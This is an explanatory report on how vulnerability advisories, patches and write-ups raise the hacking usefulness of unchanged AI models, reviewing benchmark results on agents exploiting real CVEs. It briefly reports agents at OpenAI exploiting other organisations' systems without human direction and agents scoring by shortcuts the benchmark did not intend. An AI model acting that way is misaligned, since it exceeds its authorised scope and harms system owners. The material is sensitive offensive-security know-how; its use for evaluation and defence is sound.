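# How newly published vulnerabilities and pathogen data raise the hazard of AI models already released

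## How can a model become more dangerous when nothing in it has changed?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights of a released version usually stay the same, but people keep publishing information that could help someone cause harm, such as notices of newly found software flaws, fixes for those flaws, descriptions of attacks, and datasets about pathogens. A model that could not help an attacker when it was tested for safety may be able to help later, once someone has published the information it lacked.

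Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026 and nobody has altered its weights since. On 26 August 2026, a user asks it how to get into a server that runs PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The server has two serious flaws, but no public document describes them, so the model would have to find them itself. On 27 August, PaperCut publishes a notice about the flaws. When the user asks again with the notice in the prompt, the unchanged model has the smaller task of exploiting a described flaw rather than finding an unknown one.

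This example uses real flaws and dates, with an invented model and user. GreyNoise, a company that watches internet attacks through a network of sensors, traced an attacker who used AI agents against PaperCut servers. On 31 August, four days after the notice came out, the attacker downloaded the notice and both the old and corrected versions of the software, and searched the internet for ready-made attacks.

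### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that uses the flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. A patch removes the flaw by changing the faulty part of the program, which also shows a careful reader where the flaw was. An advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability and usually says how to fix it. A CVE is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number and a short description.

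Most vulnerabilities that reach the public go through a private stage first. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has long promoted coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public hears later. The first two columns below follow the order of events in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The third adds the information that would be available at each stage to a model with no inside source.

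| Stage | What happens | What a model could read about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw | Nothing |
| Private report | The finder tells the vendor or a coordinator | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Validation and repair | The vendor confirms the report, then writes and tests a patch | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Publication | The vendor, the finder or a coordinator publishes an advisory, normally with the patch | The advisory, the CVE and the patch |
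| Patching by users | Each organisation installs the patch, some at once and some very late | All of that, plus any exploits and write-ups that others have added |

CERT/CC warns that the stages can come out of order or recur, and attackers sometimes find a flaw first. SC Media reported that PaperCut issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Before 27 August these were zero-days, vulnerabilities not yet publicly known or without a patch. NIST, the US standards institute, refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability in its glossary entry *zero day attack*, but doesn't specify who it was unknown to. For a model that depends on public documents, the relevant meaning is unknown to the public, because what a few attackers know privately makes no difference to the model.

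After disclosure, a flaw becomes an n-day, or one-day, on every system whose owner has not yet patched it. In the timeline that Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) use in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, someone discovers the flaw at *t* = 0, its description is published at *t* = 1, and the owner patches the system at some later *t* = *n*. Between 1 and *n*, the attacker has the description and the system still has the flaw. Each organisation patches on its own schedule, so *n* varies, and a flaw that one office has fixed may still be open in another.

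The private stage usually ends in planned public disclosure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an organisation that discloses a flaw under a CVE number it has assigned to publish the catalogue entry within 72 hours. The entry must name at least one affected product and generally must give the flaw's type or cause. A software supplier that assigns its own CVE numbers must also keep a place, such as a website, where anyone can read about its vulnerabilities without registering or logging in. Defenders need this information to fix flaws, but the same open access lets a model with a web connection read new advisories.

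Published vulnerabilities do not always have a patch. The CVE Program tells its members to assign numbers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, including those in products that no longer receive fixes. Some of those products stay vulnerable until their owners replace the software. CERT/CC acknowledges that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage until a remedy is available.

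### What the hazard depends on

In this report, a model's hazard is the harm it could help someone do in the world as it is on a given day. We can usefully split this hazard into four factors.

The model's ability is what its weights enable it to do with the material it gets, such as following a technical text, writing code, operating a tool, or noticing that an attempt has failed and trying another. Public information is everything published that bears on the task. Exposed targets are the systems that still have the flaw and that an attacker can reach. Safeguards on access determine who may use the model, and for what. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, for defensive security work, according to an April 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot later impose such limits on the downloaded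 copies.

In symbols, the hazard on date *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *f*(*A*, *I*(*t*), *T*(*t*), *S*(*t*)),

where *A* is ability, *I* information, *T* targets and *S* safeguards. Only *A* carries no date. The notation is no more than a bookkeeping device, and *f* has no agreed form, but it cannot be a plain sum, because a shortfall in one factor can cancel the rest. When Fang and colleagues gave the CVE descriptions of real flaws to GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models, none of the nine exploited a single one. They had the information and lacked the ability. In the same way, a very able model with a perfect advisory gets nowhere against a flaw that every user has patched.

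An advisory therefore raises *I* overnight and lowers *T* more slowly, as users install the patch. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly users patch and how quickly new flaws are published.

A release-time evaluation is a test of dangerous capabilities run once, before or at release. It is meant to measure *A*, but testers can never measure *A* alone. They have to give the model access to some documents and set it some targets, and the score depends on all three.

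An evaluation of a frozen model stays valid for what the weights can do with a given set of materials, but it can lose its validity for any question whose answer depends on what the public knows. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on future models that keep learning from their users. It argues that an evaluation of today's frozen models stays valid until the developer ships the next version, because the model tested and the model in use are identical. But in the essay's own example, evaluators ask whether an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, can help exploit known vulnerabilities, and find that it can, to a limited degree. Six months later, the known vulnerabilities include every flaw disclosed since the test, none of which the evaluators could have included, so their answer may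 no longer hold.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues also object to assessing AI systems at release as if they would not change afterwards. They are concerned with systems that adapt through experience, either through memory features or through changes to the weights. The PaperCut example does not depend on such adaptation. A model with no memory of earlier conversations would become more useful to an attacker on 27 August by just as much as one with a long memory.

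### How new information reaches fixed weights

A model's training data contains nothing published after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and warns that models may not know of later events. An older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model: the end of the training data, and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025, while the version itself is dated 29 September 2025. Its training data was therefore already about two months out of date when the model was new. If testers had switched off its web search, they would have missed whatever help it could give with flaws made public in those two months.

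Retrieval, which means supplying a model with documents while it works, lets the model use information from after its training cutoff. A language model computes its output from its weights and the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. We can write this as *y* = *g*(*θ*, *x*), where *y* is the output, *θ* the weights and *x* the text. Training changes *θ*, while retrieval changes only *x*, and a different *x* can give a very different *y*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the same distinction, noting that a model consulting an uploaded file looks something up in its context without any change to its parameters.

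The new text can enter *x* through web search. The model writes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and places the results in the context window, and the model continues with the advisory among its inputs. Anthropic's current *Models overview* lists web search and code execution as standard tools and notes that a customer's administrator can disable search. Attackers who run a model on their own equipment have no administrator to disable it. The user need not know which advisory to look for. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, in Infosecurity Magazine, described an agent running on a DeepSeek model that searched on its own for known critical CVEs and public proofs of concept after its first attempts failed.

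An agent, which is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result as text, can also download files. Fang and colleagues built one in 91 lines of code, with a web browser, search results, a terminal, a code interpreter and the ability to create and edit files. With such tools, the new material doesn't have to be prose or fit into the context window all at once. The agent can fetch the old and new versions of a whole program, read them in portions and run them. Each run shows whether the last attempt worked, which is information that no advisory contains.

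A user can also paste newly published text into the prompt. This is the simplest route and the hardest to block, because the model needs no tools or internet connection. Someone with downloaded weights on an isolated computer can read a CVE description elsewhere and type it in.

If a system retrieves a harmful document from a collection its operator controls, the operator can delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts this as an advantage of retrieval over learning, since nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But deletion doesn't work for an advisory that the CVE Program requires a supplier to keep public, and defenders would be worse off without it.

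Reading about a flaw still helps a model less than having trained on the software around it. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a model's stored knowledge of vulnerabilities goes out of date as threats change. *CVE-Factory* (2026) turned CVE descriptions into practical code-security tasks and found that models did worse on CVEs published after the models' own release. It attributes this mainly to unfamiliar code. The models may not have memorised the fixes for older CVEs, but they were familiar with the programs. One model, Qwen3-Coder, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on the older CVEs and 10.3 on the newer ones. On one newer flaw, GPT-5.1-Codex spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time. An advisory can give a model much of what it was missing by telling it where to look, but it can't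 make the model familiar with the code as a whole. New disclosures would therefore probably help a fixed model most with old, widely used programs that were well represented in its training data, and less with software written since.

### Other reasons why the danger can grow

Three other developments can make AI more dangerous after a release, and they are easy to confuse with this one. Somebody may train the released weights further, for example on examples of exploits, which changes *A*. Somebody may find better prompts or build better tools around the same weights, and so get more out of an ability the model already had. Or a developer may release a more capable model, which adds to the total danger but leaves the old model unchanged.

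In practice, these occur together. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists updated models, revised prompts, changed document collections and added tools as ordinary events in the life of one deployed system. Further training is often easy to rule out. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one pinned version whose underlying model stays constant, and anyone who keeps a copy of downloadable weights can check that the file is the same. The effect of tools is harder to rule out. The PaperCut attacker ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and GreyNoise's published account doesn't separate what the advisory contributed from what Codex did.

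An experiment can separate a published document's contribution from the model's by removing only the document and keeping the weights, the tools and the rest of the prompt constant. When Fang and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its success rate at exploiting 15 real vulnerabilities fell from 87% to 7%.

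## How much does a vulnerability advisory raise an AI agent's success?

The gap between those two rates, 80 percentage points, is a *disclosure gain*: a model's success rate with the published material minus its success rate without it, with the weights unchanged. Let *s* be the share of a set of flaws that an agent exploits, *θ* the model's weights, *h* the software and tools around the model, *x* the rest of the prompt and *d* the published material. Then the gain is

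*G* = *s*(*θ*, *h*, *x* + *d*) − *s*(*θ*, *h*, *x*).

Since only *d* changes, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from it. Comparing attackers' results before and after a real disclosure would also include the effects of any new tools and models that arrived in between. Testing the same flaws both times controls for their difficulty. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so experimenters usually give the agent several tries at each flaw. A best-of-five rate counts a flaw as exploited if at least one of five tries succeeds.

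An agent tested without a description of the flaw may still know about it from training, or may look it up if it has web search. Even without either source, it can usually assume that the program it is tested on has a flaw. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, call this a "presumption of guilt". In their tests, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.47 on single vulnerable machines but 0.16 on tasks with several machines, where most configurations included some that weren't vulnerable. Attackers also learn from a real advisory that a flaw exists. Training, web search and the assumption of a flaw all raise the success rate without the description, so the measured gain from it tends to be too small.

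### The 2024 experiment

Fang and colleagues took 14 of their 15 flaws from the CVE catalogue and the last from an academic paper on ACIDRain, a family of attacks that exploit how a website's database handles simultaneous requests. They used only open-source software because outsiders can rarely rebuild a closed-source program as it was before the patch. They also dropped any flaw they could not reproduce. The 15 flaws affected websites, Python packages and software for running isolated programs, and eight were rated high or critical in severity.

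The agent used the ReAct method, in which the model reasons before each action. Its prompt was 1,056 tokens (word fragments) long and encouraged it to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The researchers ran every test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the vulnerable system, and judged by hand whether each attempt succeeded.

With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. Its success rate per try was 40%. It failed on a web application that it could not navigate and on a flaw with a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English. The nine other models exploited none of the flaws, and neither did ZAP and Metasploit, two widely used security tools, though several of the flaws were of kinds those tools cannot test.

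Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws. It correctly identified five but failed to exploit four of them. The number of tries, rather than a lack of skill, may explain much of this. The agent may have identified each flaw in only one of its five runs, which would have left it a single chance to exploit each one. At the 40% success rate it had with a description, five such chances would produce about two exploits, not far from the one it managed.

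The agent also searched badly, typically choosing one type of attack and trying variations on it without ever trying another type. Without the description, it took nearly as many actions as with it (21.3 on average, compared with 24.3), but most of them achieved nothing.

Fifteen flaws is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of a proportion's uncertainty, runs from about 62% to 96% for 13 of 15 and from about 1% to 30% for 1 of 15. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the gain could be anywhere from about 46 to 91 percentage points. The gain is therefore real and large for these flaws, but 80 points is not a reliable estimate for another set.

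Eleven of the flaws became public after 6 November 2023, which the paper gives as GPT-4's training cutoff. When given the description, GPT-4 exploited nine of these (82%, with an interval of about 52–95%), so it was not simply repeating attacks it had memorised. The paper also reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the post-cutoff flaws unaided, but no whole number of flaws out of 11 gives that percentage (five out of nine does), so the figure is unreliable.

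### CVE-Bench and its smaller gap

A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle in a larger test. It contains 40 critical-rated flaws in free, open-source web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the address of the application and a list of eight possible goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as administrator. In the one-day setting, it also gets the short description of the flaw from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers ran three agents on GPT-4o, with up to 30 steps per try.

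According to the paper's results section, the best success rates over five tries were 13% without the description and 25% with it, a gain of about 12 points. However, the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best *one-day* rate, meaning the rate with the description. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, which would cut the gain to 2.5 points. For a single try, it lists a lower rate with the description (7%) than without it (8%).

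Differences in design could explain why this gain is smaller than the 80 points in the earlier study. The agents in CVE-Bench failed to exploit most flaws even with a description, and the gain from a description cannot exceed the success rate with it. Zhu and colleagues note that the descriptions are often brief and high-level, so the agent still has to explore. The 30-step limit probably lowered the success rate too, since one flaw in the 2024 experiment took an average of 48.6 actions and one successful attack took 100.

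The scoring also affects the results, because CVE-Bench counts any of the eight goals as a success, however the agent reaches it. An agent can therefore score by finding a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. In a payroll program, the agent AutoGPT got in through a weakness in the login form that was easier to exploit than the published flaw. Over five tries, AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them, apparently because it was free to look for easier ways in. Another agent, T-Agent, could use sqlmap, a tool that automatically finds one common class of database flaw and so does part of the work that a description would save.

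The descriptions didn't make the tests cheaper. T-Agent cost $1.70 per task with or without a description, and the other two agents cost slightly more with one. AutoGPT's average time fell from 3,642 seconds to 264, but its success rate also fell, so it may just have stopped sooner.

### Paired tests from 2026

Fan and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on a corrected version of CVE-Bench. Their baseline, a simple agent, had 16 independent tries at each flaw with a description of it and 16 without. On a single try, the description raised the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. Over 16 tries, it raised the rate by 12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and by 17.5 points for Kimi-K2.5.

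The gain from the description grew with the number of tries, because extra tries barely helped without it. Kimi-K2.5's success rate rose from 18.3% on one try to 20.0% over 16 when it had to find the flaw itself, and from 26.1% to 37.5% when it had the description. An agent that knows where to look can vary its attack until something works, while one that doesn't tends to repeat the same failure. A single-try test may therefore understate how much an advisory helps an attacker who can keep trying.

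*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 web flaws with different amounts of guidance. Some of the flaws are real, including some undisclosed ones, and the rest were planted in real applications. At the lowest level of guidance, the agent gets only the application's address. The next level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the highest adds the type of each flaw, which the paper describes as close to one-day information. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, exploited 16.1% of the flaws with the least guidance and 33.0% with more concrete hints. In separate tasks that began with the attacker already inside a company-style network, hints that could include specific CVEs raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

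*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that detailed guidance generally improved results on single flaws, but some models succeeded with simple guidance after failing with a detailed write-up. It suggests that a human solution can constrain a model that would otherwise have explored other approaches. With only five tries per task, chance could also produce a few such reversals.

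*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results comparing success with and without the vulnerability description. The researchers ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on CVE-Bench in three agent frameworks, the software that plans the work, runs the tools and keeps the notes. The description raised the success rate from 50% to 85% in the weakest framework and from 65% to 87.5% in a better one. In the researchers' own framework, where several agents test different routes in parallel and share what they learn, the rate was 97.5% without the description and 100% with it, a difference of one flaw. With the same model, a better framework therefore provided most of the improvement that the advisory would otherwise have added.

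### Is the gain largest for models of middling ability?

A weak model cannot use an advisory, and a very strong one may not need it, so we might expect the largest gain somewhere in between. Suppose an agent finds a fraction *f* of the flaws unaided and can exploit a fraction *e* of those it knows about. If the two are independent, its success rate is about *e* with the description and *ef* without, and the gain is

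*G* ≈ *e*(1 − *f*).

A weak agent with *e* = 0.05 and *f* = 0 gains 5 percentage points. One that exploits well but searches badly, with *e* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.1, gains about 77. If both fractions are 0.95, the gain is about 5.

The table sets out paired results from weaker to stronger agents.

| Model and agent | Tries per flaw | Without description | With description | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
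| GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models (Fang and colleagues) | 5 | Not run | 0% | None possible |
| GPT-4 (Fang and colleagues) | 5 | 7% | 87% | 80 |
| GPT-4o, best agent (Zhu and colleagues) | 5 | 13% | 25% | 12 |
| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent (Fan and colleagues) | 16 | 20% | 37.5% | 17.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent (Fan and colleagues) | Up to 16 | 37.5% | 45% | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.2, weakest framework (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 50% | 85% | 35 |
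| GLM-5.2, better framework (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 65% | 87.5% | 22.5 |
| GLM-5.2, strongest framework (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 |

The CVE-Bench rows, from GPT-4o down, roughly follow the expected shape. The gain is small at the lowest unaided success rates, largest where the unaided rate is 50%, and almost nothing at the highest. The self-revising agent is an exception, gaining only 7.5 points from an unaided rate of 37.5%. The rows also differ in the number of tries and perhaps in the version of the benchmark, and the drop in gain at the highest rates comes from changing the framework around one model, not from comparing models. The rows therefore only weakly support the hypothesis as a claim about models.

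The gain also falls partly because stronger agents have less room to improve. An agent that already succeeds at 97.5% of the tasks can gain at most 2.5 points. The share of unaided failures that the description turned into successes rises with ability, from about 14% for GPT-4o and 22% for Kimi-K2.5 with the simple agent to 70% and 64% for GLM-5.2 in the two weaker frameworks. So when an agent can't find a flaw for itself, an advisory may help a strong agent more than a weak one, even though the strong agent gains less overall on CVE-Bench.

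Whether a model counts as middling therefore depends on which flaws it is looking for. GPT-5.5 was the best of the six systems in *AgentCyberRange*, yet hints doubled its success on web flaws, because it found few of them alone. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on finding flaws in the core of Windows without telling them where to look. Together, the models found 58 of 228 known flaws. They also found 70 distinct zero-days, of which only 16 were found by more than one model. GLM found one zero-day that the other six models missed, although all six had inspected the faulty function early in their work. Information that singled out that function might have helped any of them.

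Models from 2026 can find serious flaws unaided. In *SoK*, a preprint that reviews the evidence on real software, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview highest among systems available to selected partners. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of its findings, in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years, and confirmed 90.6%. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was run with a published agent framework on a working company codebase, 94.5% of its reports proved true. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems without human direction.

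These percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. The hypothesis depends on *f*, the share of existing flaws that the model finds, and Lbath and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. A model could be right in nine out of ten reports and still miss most of the flaws. An advisory about one of the missed flaws could then be as useful to it as ever.

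Mythos Preview was also tested in *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives the agent a known flaw and asks for a working attack. It succeeded 157 times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. These counts are evidence about *e* but not *f*, because the agents were always given the flaw. The evidence in *SoK* concerns unaided search, so neither work provides a disclosure gain for Mythos Preview. The paired data fit the hypothesis on one set of web flaws, but they don't confirm it for the strongest models or for harder software.

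### Objections to the evidence

The samples are small even in the larger benchmark. GPT-4o's 13% and 25% are about 5 and 10 flaws out of 40, and their intervals overlap (roughly 5–26% and 14–40%). The evidence is much stronger for GLM-5.2's rise from 20 flaws to 34 in the weakest framework, where the intervals don't overlap (about 35–65% and 71–93%). The direction of the effect is also fairly consistent across studies, except for AutoGPT and a few of Fan and colleagues' comparisons. The size of the gain varies so much that an average would mean little.

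How the flaws were selected is a more serious problem. Fang's team and Zhu's both left out flaws they could not reproduce, and Fang's team gives vague CVE descriptions as one reason. A description clear enough for a researcher to reproduce the flaw is probably clear enough to help an agent, so the gain for a typical, unscreened CVE entry may well be smaller.

Critics can also object that these are mostly easy web flaws. Five of the 15 in the 2024 experiment are cross-site scripting, a common weakness that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Finding such flaws is often the hard part, and a description makes that easier. In programs such as browsers and operating systems, building the attack can be harder than finding the flaw. On *ExploitGym*, which covers such software, Wang and colleagues' framework with GLM-5.2 solved only 79 of 225 tasks, although it was given the flaw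 each time. Where *e* is low, the gain is low too. This limit will shrink as models improve, and the hints in *AgentCyberRange* already helped in attacks that spread across a network.

Memorisation is a concern mainly for the newer results. CVE-Bench consists of flaws published in mid-2024, and a model released in 2026 may well have trained on their descriptions, patches and exploits. Such a model may already know a flaw even in the zero-day setting, where it isn't given the description. That would raise its unaided success rate and hide some of the gain from an advisory, although a description might also help the model recall a memorised exploit, which would inflate the gain. The Windows study tested for memorisation by comparing flaws fixed before and after each model's cutoff. It found an odds ratio of 0.92 (after versus before), where 1 means no difference, but the 95% interval runs from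 0.46 to 1.83, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

The growth in unaided scores on CVE-Bench needs the same caution. *PenForge* (2026), an agent that builds a specialist for each target, scored 30% over five tries in January. In February, according to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. That score covered 34 of the 40 tasks in the original version of the benchmark, whose scoring had known faults. An audit had found that the scoring accepted some database attacks that never ran, which may have overstated performance by 32.5%. The scoring also passed agents that contacted a test server themselves when the task was to make the web application do so.

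Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt on ethical grounds but offered it on request, so readers cannot check from the paper alone whether the instructions favoured the agent that had a description. Useful general advice would have helped the agent with or without a description, but a prompt developed around known flaws could have left the unaided agent poorly equipped to search. Zhu and colleagues published their data and code, and later teams have run their own agents on the benchmark with and without descriptions. Most found that the description helped, though none found a gain close to 80 points.

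## Do patches, write-ups and hints help as much as a full advisory?

To exploit a flaw, an agent has to learn that it exists, find the faulty code, work out what triggers the fault, and build something that triggers it on a real system. The short descriptions that raised GPT-4's success rate from 7% to 87% helped mainly with the first two steps. The table orders published material roughly by how much work it saves an attacker.

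| Material | What it saves the attacker | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that a flaw exists | Choosing which program to search, and perhaps for what | Locating the flaw, working out the trigger, building the attack |
| A patch | Locating the faulty code | Recognising the change as a security fix, working out the trigger, building the attack |
| An advisory | Learning the type of flaw, its severity and the affected versions | Often finding the exact location, then the trigger and the attack |
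| A technical write-up | Working out the cause and the trigger | Building the attack and getting it to run |
| A working proof of concept | Building a demonstration | Adapting it to a particular target and purpose |

A patch could help more than an advisory because it shows the exact lines that were wrong, which an advisory often omits. But the patch's author may not have mentioned that the change concerns security. A working exploit can also make it easier to attack products it wasn't written for. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws, adapted an attack on the Pixel 9 phone to the Pixel 10, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

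How much a document helps also depends on the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds at the four jobs with independent probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄. Its overall success rate is

*s* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄,

and a document that completes job *i* raises the rate to *s*/*p*ᵢ. The agent therefore gains most from help with the job it does worst. If it can locate one flaw in ten but trigger eight in ten of those it locates, a document that gives the location makes it ten times as successful, while help with the trigger multiplies its success by only 1.25.

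### Adding information one step at a time

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects, giving them four different levels of information. The flaws, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs, come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs to find crashes. The agent had to produce an input that crashed the unpatched program but not the patched one.

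At level 0, the agent gets only the unpatched source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Level 3 adds the patch and the patched source code.

GPT-4.1, running in the OpenHands agent framework, reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The crash trace and the patch raised its success well above the level 1 rate. The agent received the patch only in addition to the description and the trace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the patch's own effect.

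The scoring probably exaggerates the gain from level 0 to level 1. An agent that found a different flaw from the one on record scored nothing, even though that flaw would be useful to an attacker. The descriptions were also better than average, because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite developers' patch messages and dropped any flaw whose message was too vague.

The description added little for the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. The agent reproduced 5 of them without it and 8 with it. Chance could explain so small a difference, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws at level 1.

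Scores have risen sharply since then. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 flaws. By June 2026, LLM Stats (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 68.7% for the best open-source model, GLM-5.1. All of these scores are self-reported. CyberGym's public leaderboard counts a flaw as solved if any one trial succeeds. It ranks agents only at level 1, so the rise shows how much better models have become at using a description, but not how much the description adds.

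The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. It wants developers to move to tests that also cover finding and fixing unknown flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) describes one such test, in which agents must find, prove and patch each of 920 flaws.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four, because the crash trace and patch given at higher levels reveal parts of the solution. That objection is fair if the test is meant to represent a developer who has just received a bug report. But an attacker who waits for the fix gets the same information, and Wang, Shi and colleagues designed level 3 to represent that attacker.

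### What an agent can do with a patch alone

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that starts from a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single flaw can compromise the whole machine. The system, K-Repro, gives the agent the code change, the developer's message about it, the unpatched source code and a virtual machine running the unpatched kernel. The agent has no advisory or internet access.

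The sample was 100 of the 116 flaws then available from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating attacks on Linux. Every flaw in the sample was therefore known to be exploitable, which isn't true of all the flaws that ordinary kernel patches fix.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, set to extra-high reasoning effort, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws with one run per flaw. GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort reproduced 47. Including failures, the average cost per flaw was $4.02 for Codex Max and $4.66 for Codex. Successful runs with Codex Max took 12 minutes on average. Repeating the failed runs raised Codex Max's total to 64, and further repeats added nothing.

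The developer's message made a clear difference. Eight messages gave concrete steps for triggering the flaw, and both models reproduced the flaw in six of those cases. Thirteen messages didn't acknowledge any triggerable problem, and on those Codex Max succeeded six times and the other model three. When the researchers removed all the messages and left only the code changes, Codex Max's success rate fell from 56% to 39% and the other model's from 47% to 36%.

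Some of that fall could be luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Without the messages, Codex Max lost 23 of its successes and gained 6 new ones. In a repeat of the original experiment, it lost 11 and gained 7. If the messages made no difference, a split as uneven as 23 to 6 would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. The messages therefore helped, but the code change alone was still enough for 39 flaws.

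The failures fit the idea that an agent given a patch no longer has to find the flaw but still has to understand it. In many runs, the agent set a debugger to pause the kernel at a chosen point in the code. Codex Max did this in 29 of its failed runs, and the kernel reached that point every time.

The researchers examined 13 flaws that had public write-ups but that no version of the system had reproduced. In eight, the agent had misunderstood the cause. In one case, the patch and its message both pointed to one kind of data object, but the damage occurred in a related object that neither mentioned. The public write-up would have corrected this mistake. But understanding the cause isn't always enough. Codex Max reproduced only 29% of race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, compared with 64% of other flaws.

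Pu and colleagues never ran the agent without the patch, so their results don't show how much the patch helped. They also counted a kernel crash as success, though an attacker who wants control of the machine has more work to do after the crash. Memorisation seems to have played little part, since Codex Max reproduced 59% of the flaws patched before its training cutoff and 52% of those patched after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

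### From a catalogue entry to a working exploit

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that produces working exploits rather than only crashes. It collects a CVE's description, patch and advisory, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and writes a second program to check that the exploit works. Using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, it reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) over three rounds, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. All the CVEs were published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the models' training cutoff. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

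To measure how much each kind of material helped, the team took 15 CVEs that CVE-Genie could reliably reproduce from the full record, then removed parts of that record.

| Material available | Reproduced, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Description, patch and advisory with proof of concept | 15 |
| Description and patch | 11 |
| Description and advisory with proof of concept | 10 |
| Description only | 9 |

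The last three results are too close to rank the materials, and the first is 15 only because the team selected cases that worked. How the runs failed is more informative. Without the patch, the agent often searched the wrong parts of the program until its budget ran out. Without the advisory, it could usually still write the exploit but had trouble setting up the right software versions and confirming the result.

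Developers often also add a test to a patch to make sure that the bug doesn't come back, and such a test can be close to a proof of concept. For one flaw in a program that reads database queries, CVE-Genie had no advisory but worked out the trigger from the test in nine minutes, for $0.67. With only the description, it needed two attempts, 20 minutes and $4.50.

It's less clear how much a published proof of concept helped across all 841 CVEs, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its counts for the 25 most common types of flaw add up to a success rate of 56% where the advisory included a proof of concept and 43% where it didn't. But the paper also reports that 49% of all the CVEs lacked one, as did 54% of those that CVE-Genie reproduced, which would mean that CVE-Genie did slightly better without one.

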